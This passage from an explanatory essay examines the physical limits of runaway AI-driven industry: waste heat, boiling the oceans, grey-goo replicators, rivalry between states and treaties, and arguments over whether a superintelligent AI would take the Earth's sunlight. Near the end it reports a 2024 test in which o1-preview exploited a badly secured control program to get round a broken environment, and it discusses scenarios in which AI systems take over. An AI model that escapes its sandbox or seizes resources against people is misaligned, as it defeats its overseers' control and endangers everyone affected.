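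Balbi and Lingam conclude that a civilisation whose energy use grows by about 1 percent a year makes its planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, unless it stops that growth or moves its industry into space. The result depends little on the exact limit on energy use, because at that rate a tenfold error in the limit would change the time by only about 230 years.

Nachtrieb and Smith expect trouble much sooner. They calculate that if energy demand grew by 15 percent a year, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100 °C in 67 years. Two choices distort this date, in opposite directions:

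- Their figures imply a starting temperature of about −19 °C, which is how warm the Earth looks from space, not how warm it is at the surface. They therefore put the limit at about 440 petawatts, far above the 12 to 31 petawatts at which a runaway might begin. Demand growing at 15 percent would reach that range in 43 to 49 years.
- The 15 percent is the recent growth rate of electricity use by AI, but they apply it to all the energy people use. AI used only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, or roughly 0.05 terawatts. Starting from there, the same growth would take more than 80 years to reach 12 petawatts.

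#### The claim of an abrupt collapse

In their March 2026 preprint *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu warn that waste heat from AI and its power plants could make the living world fail through "an abrupt ecological phase shift". They correctly distinguish solar and wind power from fuels that add new heat, and they are right that energy use on Earth can't grow forever.

The claim of a sudden collapse has little support. Zhu and Zhu draw four possible paths for energy use below or through a limit, but they give no number for the limit, so nobody can tell how close the present economy is to it. They use no climate model, and their five references are all physics works. They appeal to catastrophe theory, which describes mathematically how gradual pressure can cause sudden jumps in a system, but it doesn't show whether the Earth is near one.

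The Earth radiates about 240 watts per square metre and could radiate around 300, though they also write that its heat outlet is "already performing near maximum capacity". AI's present electricity use adds about 0.0001 watts per square metre.

The preprint leaves out better evidence for abrupt change. Models of linked extinctions suggest that 6 °C of warming could collapse biodiversity, and a runaway greenhouse would also be an abrupt shift. But reaching 6 °C through waste heat alone would take about 200 times present energy use. Waste heat would therefore be a danger only with a vastly larger industry, and carbon dioxide from power plants is the more immediate problem.

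### Could machines boil the oceans?

*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an AI might use so much power that the oceans would be "boiled off as coolant for computation". The book argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

The oceans weigh about 1.37 × 10²¹ kilograms. Heating a kilogram of seawater from its average of about 4 °C to 100 °C takes roughly 0.4 megajoules, and evaporating it takes another 2.26:

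1.37 × 10²¹ kg × 2.65 MJ/kg ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules

The sunlight that strikes the Earth in a year carries about 5.5 × 10²⁴ joules. At that rate, supplying enough energy to boil the oceans would take more than 600 years, even if the planet reflected no light and lost no heat to space. Machines that ran on this sunlight therefore could not boil the oceans within the lifetime of anyone now alive.

As the oceans boiled, steam would add to the weight of the atmosphere, and the higher pressure would raise the boiling point of the remaining water above 100 °C. Goldblatt and Watson note that some liquid ocean would remain until the water reached 374 °C. This changes the total energy needed to boil the oceans only modestly, because hotter water needs less energy to evaporate.

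Even a runaway greenhouse would take a long time to evaporate the ocean. In the simulations by Chaverot and colleagues, it took more than a century to evaporate the equivalent of a layer of water 15 metres deep. The ocean contains about 180 times as much water, so at that rate it would last some 18,000 years.

#### What fusion would change

Fusion power would not be limited by the amount of sunlight reaching Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that seawater contains enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fusion plants could use as fuel, to release 1.58 × 10³¹ joules. This is more than 4,000 times the energy needed to boil that seawater. The table is based on the assumption that up to 31 petawatts of the added heat escapes to space and the rest goes into the oceans.

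| Fusion power | Comparison | Time to evaporate the oceans |
|---|---|---|
| 6 petawatts | Solar film on all land | Never, if the Earth stays below the runaway threshold |
| 174 petawatts | All sunlight striking the Earth | 800 years |
| 1,000 petawatts | 50,000 times present energy use | 120 years |
| 10,000 petawatts | 500,000 times present energy use | 11 years |

Boiling the oceans within a human lifetime is therefore possible in principle, but it would take far more power than the sunlight reaching Earth could supply. That power would have to come from fusion or be beamed to Earth, and nobody has yet built a commercial fusion plant.

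Heat from energy use would kill people long before it boiled the oceans. Suppose fusion power started at today's energy use and doubled every year. The top 100 metres of the sea would absorb a great deal of heat and delay the warming, but by about the eleventh year the plants would have released enough to warm that layer by 12 °C. Evaporating the oceans would take roughly 2,000 times as much heat, which the plants would have released by about the twenty-second year.

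### Would heat stop the machines?

A warming of 9 °C would barely slow the machines. The most efficient power plant possible turns a share 1 − T_c/T_h of its heat into work, where T_h is the temperature of the steam and T_c that of the surroundings, both in kelvin. With steam at 600 °C, that share would fall only from 67 to 66 percent. Silicon solar panels would lose about 3 percent of their output. Many chips can run at 80 °C or more, so slightly warmer cooling air would affect them little.

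Crowding the factories together would be a bigger problem. Factories using 6 petawatts on 1 percent of the land would give off about 4,000 watts per square metre, four times the heat of the midday sun, so they would have to spread out or pump the heat into the sea. Boiling seawater would cool the machines, but the heat would stay on Earth because steam releases it when it condenses into rain. As the oceans warmed towards their rising boiling point, they would also become too hot to cool ordinary chips.

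A runaway greenhouse would eventually destroy the machines as well. Polyethylene melts at just over 100 °C and aluminium at 660 °C, both well below the final surface temperature. Machines that could plan ahead would therefore have reason to limit the heat they release on Earth or to expand elsewhere.

*Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) suggests using radiators in space to get around the Earth's heat limit. Zhu and Zhu caution that equipment in orbit can lose heat only by radiation, because it is in a vacuum, and needs radiators that cover several square kilometres. That area is manageable. A panel at 60 °C that radiates from both sides gives off about 1,400 watts per square metre, so getting rid of a gigawatt takes about 0.7 square kilometres of radiator. Solar panels with 25 percent efficiency would need four times that area to supply the gigawatt.

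Launching equipment into space would also heat the Earth. If a launch burned 0.5 gigajoules of fuel per kilogram of cargo and each kilogram of equipment used 20 watts, both illustrative figures, the equipment would have to run in space for nearly ten months before the heat it kept off Earth equaled the heat from its launch. Factories built on the Moon from local materials would avoid most of the launch heat.

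The machines' need for cooling would make them move to space, but too late to protect people. New heat of 8 petawatts could make large regions deadly to people, while the machines might face no serious limit until 12 petawatts or more. To keep the extra warming below 1.5 °C, their owners would have to limit new heat on Earth to about 1 petawatt, three doublings below 8 petawatts.

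## Could microscopic replicators consume the living world?

Known physics doesn't rule out microscopic machines that feed on living things and copy themselves within minutes, but nobody has built one or produced a complete design. If they existed, they could destroy most life on land within weeks or months, limited mainly by their own waste heat. Similar machines that ran on sunlight would not face that limit and could block much of the Earth's sunlight within about a week.

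### Drexler's two dangers

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed *assemblers*, devices smaller than most living cells that would build objects by placing molecules one at a time. An assembler that could build almost anything could also build another assembler.

In a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint, Drexler warned that artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the time could crowd out real plants and cover the world in inedible foliage. He also warned that tough artificial "bacteria" able to digest anything might spread like pollen and turn the living world to dust within days.

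The second danger became known as *grey goo*, though the replicators need not be grey or sticky. Drexler explained that the name emphasizes that machines able to wipe out life might be less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass. Freitas (2000) preferred the term *ecophagy*, meaning that replicators consume the living world as raw material. His paper *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* made the first systematic estimate of how fast this could happen.

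### How fast could they multiply and spread?

Drexler had designed a molecular arm of 4 million atoms that could put about a million molecules in place every second. Freitas assumed that the simplest free-living replicator would need two such arms and a small computer, about 70 million atoms in all, and could copy itself in about 100 seconds. Drexler also designed a general-purpose molecular factory that would take about 1,000 seconds to make its own mass.

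Faster arms might in theory cut the time to one second, but they would heat the machine and make its parts shake. A force sensor that gives a wrong reading 0.2 percent of the time near room temperature would do so 16 percent of the time at about 730 °C.

Freitas put the mass of all living things at 5 trillion tonnes. About 23 percent of that is carbon, which he took as the most that could become replicators. Growing from a single machine to that mass, 1.2 trillion tonnes, takes about 109 doublings. That is about three hours if each doubling takes 100 seconds, or 30 hours if each takes 1,000 seconds. Freitas estimates about two hours for the faster case because he assumes that each new part starts working before the rest of the machine is finished.

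The machines would also have to reach their food. Freitas estimates the shortest time to spread over the globe as

t = √(4πR² / N) / v

where R is the Earth's radius, N is the number of evenly spaced release sites and v is the speed of travel. Machines this small would drift with the wind at about 10 metres a second. From one site they would need about a month, from 10,000 sites six hours, and from a million sites 40 minutes. An accident would start in one place, so the end of the world in an afternoon would require somebody to plan it.

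### Why living things and not rock?

Ordinary rock contains very little usable energy. Its natural radioactivity supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while Freitas expects working nanomachines to need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre. Living matter provides both carbon and fuel. The average square metre of land holds about 10 kilograms of it, containing about 100 megajoules of chemical energy. That is at least ten times the energy sunlight delivers to the same area in a working day. As explained earlier, oxygen would not run short.

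Some other elements are much scarcer. The table compares three published designs for nanomachine parts with the human body, which Freitas uses to represent living matter, and the Earth's crust. The last column divides the largest requirement for each element by the element's abundance in the richer source.

| Element | Share of the designs | Share of the human body | Share of the crust | Longest delay in copying |
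|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 20–58% | 23% | 0.03% | 3 times |
| Silicon | 4–53% | 0.03% | 28% | 2 times |
| Phosphorus | 0–9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 13 times |
| Nitrogen | 4–25% | 1.3% | 0.005% | 19 times |
| Fluorine | 0–0.8% | 0.004% | 0.03% | 26 times |
| Sulphur | 4–8% | 0.2% | 0.05% | 41 times |

A machine that had to wait for sulphur could take more than an hour to copy itself instead of 100 seconds. Living things contain enough sulphur for at most about a fifth of the 1.2 trillion tonnes of machines, so the rest of the sulphur would have to come from soil or seawater, unless a better design needed less.

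Freitas thought the greatest near-term risk came from much simpler machines that could digest only one uniform material, such as tyre rubber or the tar in asphalt. The world's roads contain about 30 billion tonnes of asphalt, and traffic would carry the machines between roads. An outbreak would wreck transport but would not consume forests or people.

### The heat limit

Drexler estimated that building with molecules would give off about 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram of finished product, unless the designers made a special effort to save energy. If too many replicators worked at once, they would cook their own food. Freitas therefore calculated the shortest time in which the last doubling could take place without pushing the Earth's surface above a temperature T:

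t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P)

E is the heat that the last doubling releases and P is the incoming sunlight. The other term is the heat that the Earth radiates at temperature T, where σ is a physical constant and ε, which he set at 0.97, is how well the surface radiates. Without replicators, this simplified Earth is at 8 °C.

| Surface temperature | At 0.1 megajoules per kilogram | At 10 | At 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
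| 12 °C (4 °C of warming) | 14 hours | 2 months | 19 months |
| 27 °C | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 100 °C | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |

The top right-hand figure is the source of Freitas's best-known conclusion, that replicators would need about 20 months to consume the living world if they warmed it by only 4 °C. He thought this was close to the amount of warming that climate scientists would notice immediately. Faster replicators would run hotter and be detected sooner. Above 100 °C, living things would boil, and the machines would lose the watery solutions their chemistry needs.

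The 20-month figure covers only the last doubling. Once heat limits growth, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so all the slow doublings together take twice as long as the last one alone. In Freitas's 27 °C example, replicators multiply freely until they weigh 50 million tonnes, 0.001 percent of all living matter. The remaining 17 doublings take about seven months.

But by Freitas's own figures, these times are much too long. In his table, he counts 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter, although only 23 percent of that matter could become replicators, and only half of those would be new in the last doubling. Correcting for both reduces the heat to about a ninth and the 19 months to about two. His original total is also five times the energy he says burning all living matter would release, so the living world couldn't fuel it.

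Consuming the living world over two months would still produce unmistakable heat, averaging about 70 watts per square metre of land, more than a third of the sunlight there. But half of the replicators' food would already be gone by the time the heat reached that level, so a useful warning would have to come much earlier. That is probably possible, because a single tonne of replicators that copied itself every 100 seconds would give off a gigawatt, as much as a large power station generates.

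Heat also limits how fast replicators could consume the life on any one patch of ground. A square metre of ground at 100 °C radiates about 1,100 watts, so the 100 megajoules in the living matter above it would take at least a day to escape. Only machines far more efficient than those in Drexler's main estimate could strip the land in hours.

The regrowth of forests and ocean life would also hinder very slow replicators. Freitas estimates that replicators would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 percent of all living matter each year to outpace regrowth.

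### Replicators that need no living food

Freitas also considered "grey plankton", machines that would multiply by feeding on methane deposits under the seabed and then move onto land. These deposits hold at least ten times as much carbon as living things. He calculated that the machines' heat would become noticeable when they weighed about 20,000 tonnes in total, but only if someone were measuring deep-water temperatures around the world.

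"Grey lichen" would be made of elements common in rock and run on sunlight. Covering all land, it would collect about 6 petawatts, the same as Binder's solar film, and after 2.6 years it would weigh as much as everything now alive. Plants would die long before that, because a very thin layer is enough to shade them. If building it takes 100 megajoules per kilogram, a layer one micrometre thick would collect the energy used to build it in about an hour and a half, compared with 28 hours for Binder's film. This is Drexler's first danger, artificial plants. It has attracted less attention than grey goo, but it would not need to digest living things and would add little new heat.

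#### Machines that block the Sun

"Grey dust" would float in the air and build itself from carbon dioxide, water vapour, nitrogen and oxygen. Such a machine would be very hard to design. Of the three designs in Freitas's comparison, one is 91 percent carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, the elements in those gases. The other two are less than 40 percent.

Ultraviolet light would destroy the smallest machines, so Freitas gives each one a graphite shield, which makes it about half a micrometre across. He assumes a replication time of 46 minutes. At that rate, copies of one machine would darken the whole sky in two days, and would go from blocking 1 percent of the light to blocking all of it in three and a half hours. The machines would then weigh about 370 million tonnes in total and contain less than a tenth of a percent of the carbon in the air. After that, growth would slow because the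 machines would shade one another.

Several of these assumptions overstate the threat from the dust. The machines would drift at random and overlap, so when their combined area equalled the Earth's surface they would block about 63 percent of the light, not all of it. The assumed replication time is also shorter than Freitas's own formula for solar energy gives. With 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, the average at a sunny site, darkening the sky would take about five days and there would be nine hours of warning. Dust from a single site would then take weeks to spread around the world.

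Even so, this may be the most dangerous of his scenarios. In the shading experiments described earlier, cereals lost roughly half their yield at 50 percent shade. A worldwide loss of 63 percent of the light would ruin most staple harvests.

### How Freitas would stop them

Freitas proposed infrared satellites that would scan the whole Earth for unexplained hot spots, supplemented by direct sampling of soil, sea and air. He also wanted a long-term research programme on defences and an immediate international moratorium on building free-living artificial replicators.

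His defence against grey dust is a net with holes under half a micrometre wide. Small robots that cannot copy themselves would carry pieces of the net into the sky from a million launch sites, about one per town, each holding 88 kilograms of robots. They could sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day, though they would need a way to avoid harming birds and insects.

Some replicators might multiply undetected before they start to do damage. Freitas imagined finding them with 10²¹ microscopic devices that would enter every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. Together, the devices would fill only 1,000 cubic metres and use about 10 gigawatts.

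He gave three reasons to expect the defenders to win. They could stockpile equipment, they would not have to copy themselves while fighting, and a complicated machine is easier to break than to build. The computer scientist Bill Joy, who had called for an end to such research, replied that a shield of this kind seemed "so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone trying to deploy it.

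### Finney's objections

The programmer Hal Finney welcomed the numbers but rejected the reassuring conclusion. In the mailing-list post *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000), he pointed out that the 20-month figure assumes replicators designed to stay hidden until the end. People would notice the destruction of New York regardless of the global temperature.

He also objected to the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram. An attacker who wanted to avoid detection would prioritize energy efficiency, and by Freitas's own figures, plants need only 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. At 10 megajoules, the seven months in the 27 °C example would shrink to about three weeks.

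Finney's last complaint was that Freitas matched attackers less efficient than grass against inspectors that could search every cell on the planet. Such inspectors would be among the most advanced nanotechnology imaginable, and Finney wrote that grey goo could have destroyed the world ten times over before anyone built them.

Robert Bradbury, who had reviewed drafts of Freitas's paper, replied the next day in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (Bradbury, 2000). He agreed that replicators could not stay hidden for 20 months and said the paper was meant to set limits. He argued that the difference between 7 and 20 months would hardly matter, because people who had prepared weapons in advance could deploy them within days or weeks, while 20 months would not be enough to save people who had not prepared.

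Bradbury argued that machines can save a lot of energy only by working slowly, and he knew of no evidence that a replicator could be both fast and efficient. Bacteria are both, at least down to Finney's 10 megajoules. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (Mehta and Kondev, 2025) gives about 10 megajoules per kilogram of new cell material as typical of single-celled organisms. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes, and in rich broth it gives off about 5 megajoules per kilogram of dry cell, according to measurements used in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012).

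The broth supplies ready-made building blocks, and a bacterium doesn't have to make diamond, which stores far more energy than protein does. Bradbury may therefore be right about the hard, carbon-rich machines that Drexler had in mind. But 100 megajoules is an engineering guess, and a good designer might need less. At 10 megajoules, with the correction to Freitas's heat total, the last doubling at 4 °C of warming would take about a week.

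Bradbury conceded that the paper should have treated early and mature nanotechnology separately, but insisted that attackers and defenders would have roughly equal technology. That might be true in a long arms race, but the first attacker could strike before anyone had built defences.

### What holds real organisms back?

The living world is already full of replicators. Bacteria can double in minutes, and the fastest cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, double in about two hours in the laboratory. Yet no single species has ever taken over, which Bradbury found reassuring.

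Lack of food is usually the first limit on the growth of living things. Freitas notes that a lack of iron limits plankton across the open ocean, even where light and water are plentiful. Mehta and Kondev estimate that bacteria deep in the ocean crust, where energy is very scarce, take between 1 and 100 years to double, although their basic chemistry resembles that of bacteria that double in minutes. No known organism can digest every kind of living matter.

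Viruses and predators are the next obstacle. According to Freitas, a cubic metre of seawater contains about a trillion bacteria and 30 trillion viruses, many of which infect bacteria. Small animals and single-celled predators eat many of the bacteria that survive. Light also limits the growth of algae, because a dense bloom shades itself just as grey dust would.

Machines would face the same shortages of nutrients and light as living things do, but nothing alive has evolved to eat or infect diamond, so the history of life is less reassuring than Bradbury suggests. Cyanobacteria also changed the whole planet when they added oxygen to the air more than two billion years ago, although this took many millions of years.

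### Does physics set a minimum time or heat?

England tried to derive the least heat that any self-replicating system must give off. His argument starts from the second law of thermodynamics. A process that almost never runs backwards must produce a lot of entropy, which usually means heat, and a new bacterium almost never falls apart into the food from which it grew. In its simplest form, his result is

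entropy produced per copy ≥ ln(g / δ)

where g is the rate at which the replicator copies itself and δ is the rate at which copies turn back into their ingredients. Fast growth and durable copies both raise the minimum.

For example, England considers an RNA molecule that copies itself every hour and lasts about four years. It must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and the reaction that drives it supplies about 10. DNA lasts for tens of millions of years, which raises the minimum to 16, so the same reaction could not copy DNA that quickly. England's 2012 preprint also estimates that *E. coli* gives off less than three times the minimum heat.

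If this claim were correct, tough machines would have to be either slow or hot. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, shows that the claim doesn't follow. Suppose copies turned back into their ingredients at a steady rate, without help from other copies. Thermodynamics would then require the ingredients to assemble on their own at least as fast as the replicator copies itself, so it would hardly count as a replicator.

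Real replicators decay in other ways. Dead bacteria do not turn back into sugar and oxygen, and their death rate has no fixed connection with the heat of growth. When Kolchinsky puts the real death rate of *E. coli* into the formula, the minimum heat falls below the energy in one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel. The bacterium produces about 50 billion times that minimum. England's formula therefore can't guarantee that grey goo would be hot enough to detect.

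Mehta and Kondev looked for the shortest possible doubling time instead. They divide the number of chemical bonds that a molecule must form to copy itself, about 7,400 for the protein-making machinery of a cell, by the fastest rate at which molecules can meet and react. The answer depends enormously on the energy barrier that each reaction has to cross:

| Energy barrier | Shortest doubling time |
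|---|---|
| 0.4 electronvolts | 10 seconds |
| 0.5 electronvolts | 8 minutes |
| 1 electronvolt | about 3,000 years |

The fastest known bacterium takes about ten minutes to replicate. The calculation applies only loosely to machines that move molecules with mechanical arms, but it does not rule out Freitas's replication time of 100 seconds.

### Could anyone build them?

The Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley argued in a public dispute with Drexler in the early 2000s that assemblers could not work as Drexler described. He said that an arm made of atoms would be too thick to work in such a small space, and that the atoms it carried would stick to it. Drexler answered that enzymes and ribosomes already build with molecules. Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work in water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon. Neither could settle the matter by experiment.

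Grey goo would need more than an assembler. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes a list of five abilities that a single tiny package would have to combine:

- movement through the environment;
- a shell against chemicals and ultraviolet light;
- a full set of plans and a computer to follow them;
- the means to break down whatever it finds into simple materials;
- the means to build those materials into new machines.

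The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which drew up the list, concludes that nobody could create grey goo by accident. It sees little military or commercial use for grey goo, but warns of blackmailers and irresponsible hobbyists. Its confidence about accidents is reasonable for an industry that never builds free-living replicators, but would be misplaced if somebody were already experimenting with them.

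Molecular manufacturing may not need microscopic replicators. In a 2004 paper that Freitas quotes, Chris Phoenix and Drexler argue that it could use *nanofactories*, in which tiny tools are fixed in place and useless outside the factory. The tools would not need to move about, live off natural resources or mutate. Phoenix and Drexler considered weapons made in such factories a more serious danger than runaway replicators, because they would be easier to build and more attractive to governments. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that fear of grey goo had drawn attention away from such problems.

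Other safeguards would let machines copy themselves only under outside control. Freitas and Merkle recommend broadcasting instructions to the replicators, so that they carry no plans of their own, or making them depend on a "vitamin" part that only people can supply. But a safe design doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous one. *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers* recounts a conversation in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil called the turn away from self-replicating assemblers largely political. He expected people would still need them to defend against malicious ones.

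*Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reported that nobody could build a runaway replicator with the tools of the time. As of late 2026, scientists can push single atoms across a surface with a fine probe and fold DNA into simple moving devices, but nobody has publicly demonstrated a molecular arm that builds a second arm, let alone a replicator that gets its energy and materials from a forest.

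Altered living cells are much closer to reality, because they already have all five abilities. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of the normal ones. Viruses, predators and immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, which would then escape one of the main checks on ordinary microbes. The scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least ten years away, and they called for a halt to research aimed at making them.

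## Would anyone expand that far, and would people keep their sunlight?

Rivalry between states could push machine industry far beyond what people need. But no country has enough land to generate a petawatt of solar power on its own, so covering the planet would require the consent or defeat of many governments. Machines outside human control would not need anyone's consent. Once they could build in space, they would lose very little by sparing the Earth, and researchers disagree mainly about whether they would have any reason to accept even that small loss.

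### How much would people want?

In a podcast interview with Wiblin, Carl Shulman, who has long studied how AI could transform the economy, calculates that harvesting 5 to 10 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would provide about a million watts per person. A human brain runs on 20 watts and a human body on 100. If machines became as energy-efficient as human brains and bodies, each person's share could power 50,000 artificial minds or 10,000 human-sized robots.

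At $100 an hour, a mind working around the clock would do $876,000 of work a year, and 50,000 of them would do about $44 billion. Wages would collapse once this labour was plentiful, so the figure measures work rather than forecasting income, but it still shows why investors and governments would find expansion attractive.

Giving each of the world's 8.3 billion people a million watts would take 8.3 petawatts. The plastic solar film in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* would yield about 6 petawatts if it covered all the world's land. People could not all get that much power from panels on the ground and still keep their fields.

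Ordinary consumption would need much less. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If energy use grew tenfold too, film on about 3 percent of the land could supply it. People might then want custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care, but they seem unlikely to trade their farmland for these. A government that fears its neighbour has no similar limit on how much it wants.

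### Why one country's restraint might not last

Binder argues that governments could slow an industrial explosion but would find it very hard to prevent. If one US state bans the robots, companies build their factories in a neighbouring state, which collects the profits. If the United States gives up the robots and China does not, China soon has a much larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots, and there would always be a temptation to cheat.

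The prospect of military power strengthens the temptation to expand. If output doubles every year, a country that starts two years before its rival has four times the rival's output, and it needs no workers to turn that output into weapons. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss how doubling a rival's output could give a country the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology.

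Some governments would also face fewer constraints on expansion. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* singles out China and the Gulf states as countries with strong industry and looser rules. Shulman thinks the United Arab Emirates, which built up Dubai by welcoming businesses, would welcome robot factories too if they could raise incomes a hundredfold. Binder adds that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. A state that relied on machines instead could ignore people who objected to losing their land, as some rulers who live off oil revenue ignore their people now.

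#### Would one willing country be enough?

One willing government could start an industrial explosion, but it would soon run out of its own land. Covering all of the United Arab Emirates with solar film would generate about 3.3 terawatts, a sixth of the world's present energy use. Covering either China or the United States would generate just under 400 terawatts, and covering Russia, the largest country, would generate at most 700 terawatts.

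To go further with solar power, a country would need its neighbours' land, the sea or space. The open ocean beyond national waters covers roughly 220 million square kilometres, enough for about 9 petawatts if the solar film could survive the waves. A country with several times its rivals' industrial output might also take their land. Binder's argument therefore supports the possibility of a dangerous concentration of power more strongly than that of solar panels on every continent.

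Fusion plants need little land, so one country could use them to overheat the rest of the world. A state that builds over its own fields loses its own harvests, but the heat it releases warms every country. It therefore has more reason to protect its farmland than to limit its heat.

### Votes, rules and treaties

Local people can already stop a large development. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that US voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots on 3 November 2026. They approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres, including five full bans and twelve partial ones, and defeated 13 that supported development. Earlier that year, voters had also backed limits in all six local ballots on data centres.

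In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Fifty acres of solar film would generate only about 8 megawatts, so a rule like this would require a vote on almost any solar field big enough to matter.

Voters' worries about data centres would apply even more to machines that covered whole regions. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists water and electricity demand, noise, land use and strain on local grids. In an October poll, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Yet Ohio already has more than 200 operating, and a ban in one town does not stop a company from building in the next.

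National rules would reach further, though they might not slow growth much. In Moorhouse's summary of his interview with Binder, the estimate of a yearly doubling holds even under heavy regulation. The US data behind it come from firms that already need permits and have to follow safety rules. A law that capped the total area of panels, however, would directly limit the size of the industry. The review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes that explosive growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is unwarranted, partly because nobody knows how strongly governments would regulate.

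#### Could rivals agree on a limit?

A treaty that limited the size of the machine economy would be easier to verify than one that banned AI, because satellites can photograph thousands of square kilometres of new solar panels, while software fits on a hard drive. Rivals have reversed an arms race before. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today.

But that race took four decades to reach its peak, and an industry that keeps doubling would leave governments much less time. Suppose other countries needed a month to confirm a breach and respond. A violator whose industry doubled every year would grow it by 6 percent in that month, while one whose industry doubled every 16 days would grow it 3.7-fold. A treaty could plausibly restrain an industry that doubled every year, but at the faster pace governments would need inspectors on site and an agreed response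 before anyone cheated.

Other limits have lasted partly because countries gave up little by accepting them. A treaty has banned mining in Antarctica since 1998, but ice and distance make mining there unattractive anyway. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists races to grab resources in space among the challenges that fast technological progress could bring. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space, but it doesn't limit how much sunlight their machines may collect.

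### The argument that machines would take the sunlight

People might lose the power to choose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, argued in 2024 that a superintelligent AI with no concern for people would not leave the Earth its light. He was answering a popular claim that the solar system is so large that such an AI would have no use for this planet. His argument runs:

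1. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. If machines collected everything else, leaving that much for the Earth would cost them the same tiny share of their income.
2. A small cost is still a cost. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77. His wealth alone gives a stranger no reason to expect $77 from him.
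3. Trade does not save people who have nothing the machines need, because the machines may gain more from people's land and light than from their work.
4. Developers train AI on harder and harder problems, and this rewards systems that don't give up. Some of these systems will keep collecting energy long after they have plenty. If one company builds an easygoing AI, that company or a competitor will later build a more ambitious one.

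On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to food. A person needs about 100 watts to live, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to use that power to feed people only if it values the result more than anything else it could do with the power. Similarly, most people don't keep the nearest anthill well fed with sugar, though they could easily afford to.

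The 800 gigawatts cover only the energy in food. Growing the food under electric lights would take about 100 terawatts by the earlier estimate, which is still one part in 3.8 trillion of the Sun's output.

They also point out that the machines would start on Earth, where the oceans would be the nearest coolant and the planet's rock the nearest building material. Any delay would also put more distant galaxies out of reach as the universe expands. The size of the solar system would not protect people during this early stage, when the machines would have only the Earth to use.

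#### Trade

The economic law of comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the weaker party in a trade earns enough to live on, and it assumes that both parties stay alive. It shows only that two parties can both gain from trade, even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it does relatively well.

The 650 square metres of land that can grow one person's grain could instead hold solar film generating 26 kilowatts. That would power 260 robots if each used as little energy as a human body. To outbid the robots for the plot, a person would have to be worth more to the machines than all 260 of them. Horses were in a similar position when cars arrived, and their numbers then fell sharply.

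The AI researcher Matthew Barnett replied to Yudkowsky that those who take things by force also lose something, because victims fight back and other AI systems may stop dealing with one that robs its partners. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, which has no army, but the occupation would cost more than it brought in. By the same logic, an AI would leave people alone if it would lose even slightly more than it gained by killing them.

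This is a good reason to expect peace while there are several AI systems of similar strength and people can still do damage. It gives little reason to expect peace from a single system that could kill everyone with almost no effort or loss, which is the case Yudkowsky has in mind.

#### Goals without an end

Yudkowsky's example of an AI that doesn't give up comes from a 2024 test in which OpenAI's model o1-preview had to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden text. The computer failed to start because of a fault in the test, so the model scanned the network, found a badly secured control program and used it to start a new copy of the computer that printed the text.

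The model was resourceful, but its task ended once it had the text, and more computers would not have helped after that. Training can also produce systems that reduce their effort once success is assured. HexHex, a program that learned the board game Hex, was rewarded only for winning, and it doesn't try to finish quickly once it is sure to win. When its developers penalised long games, the program either took as long as before or played worse.

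Yudkowsky replies that limits of this kind may not last. A lazy AI wouldn't object to building a successor that wasn't lazy, and an AI with a hundred goals would have a reason to keep seeking energy if a little more would always serve just one of them. This is plausible for some systems, but it doesn't follow that such a system would overpower all the others, or that companies would fail to train for restraint. Customers want an AI that persists but also stops when the job is done.

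### Would slight concern for people be enough?

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Yudkowsky had refuted only a weak argument about trade. Shlegeris thinks, for other reasons, that superintelligent machines would probably not kill everyone.

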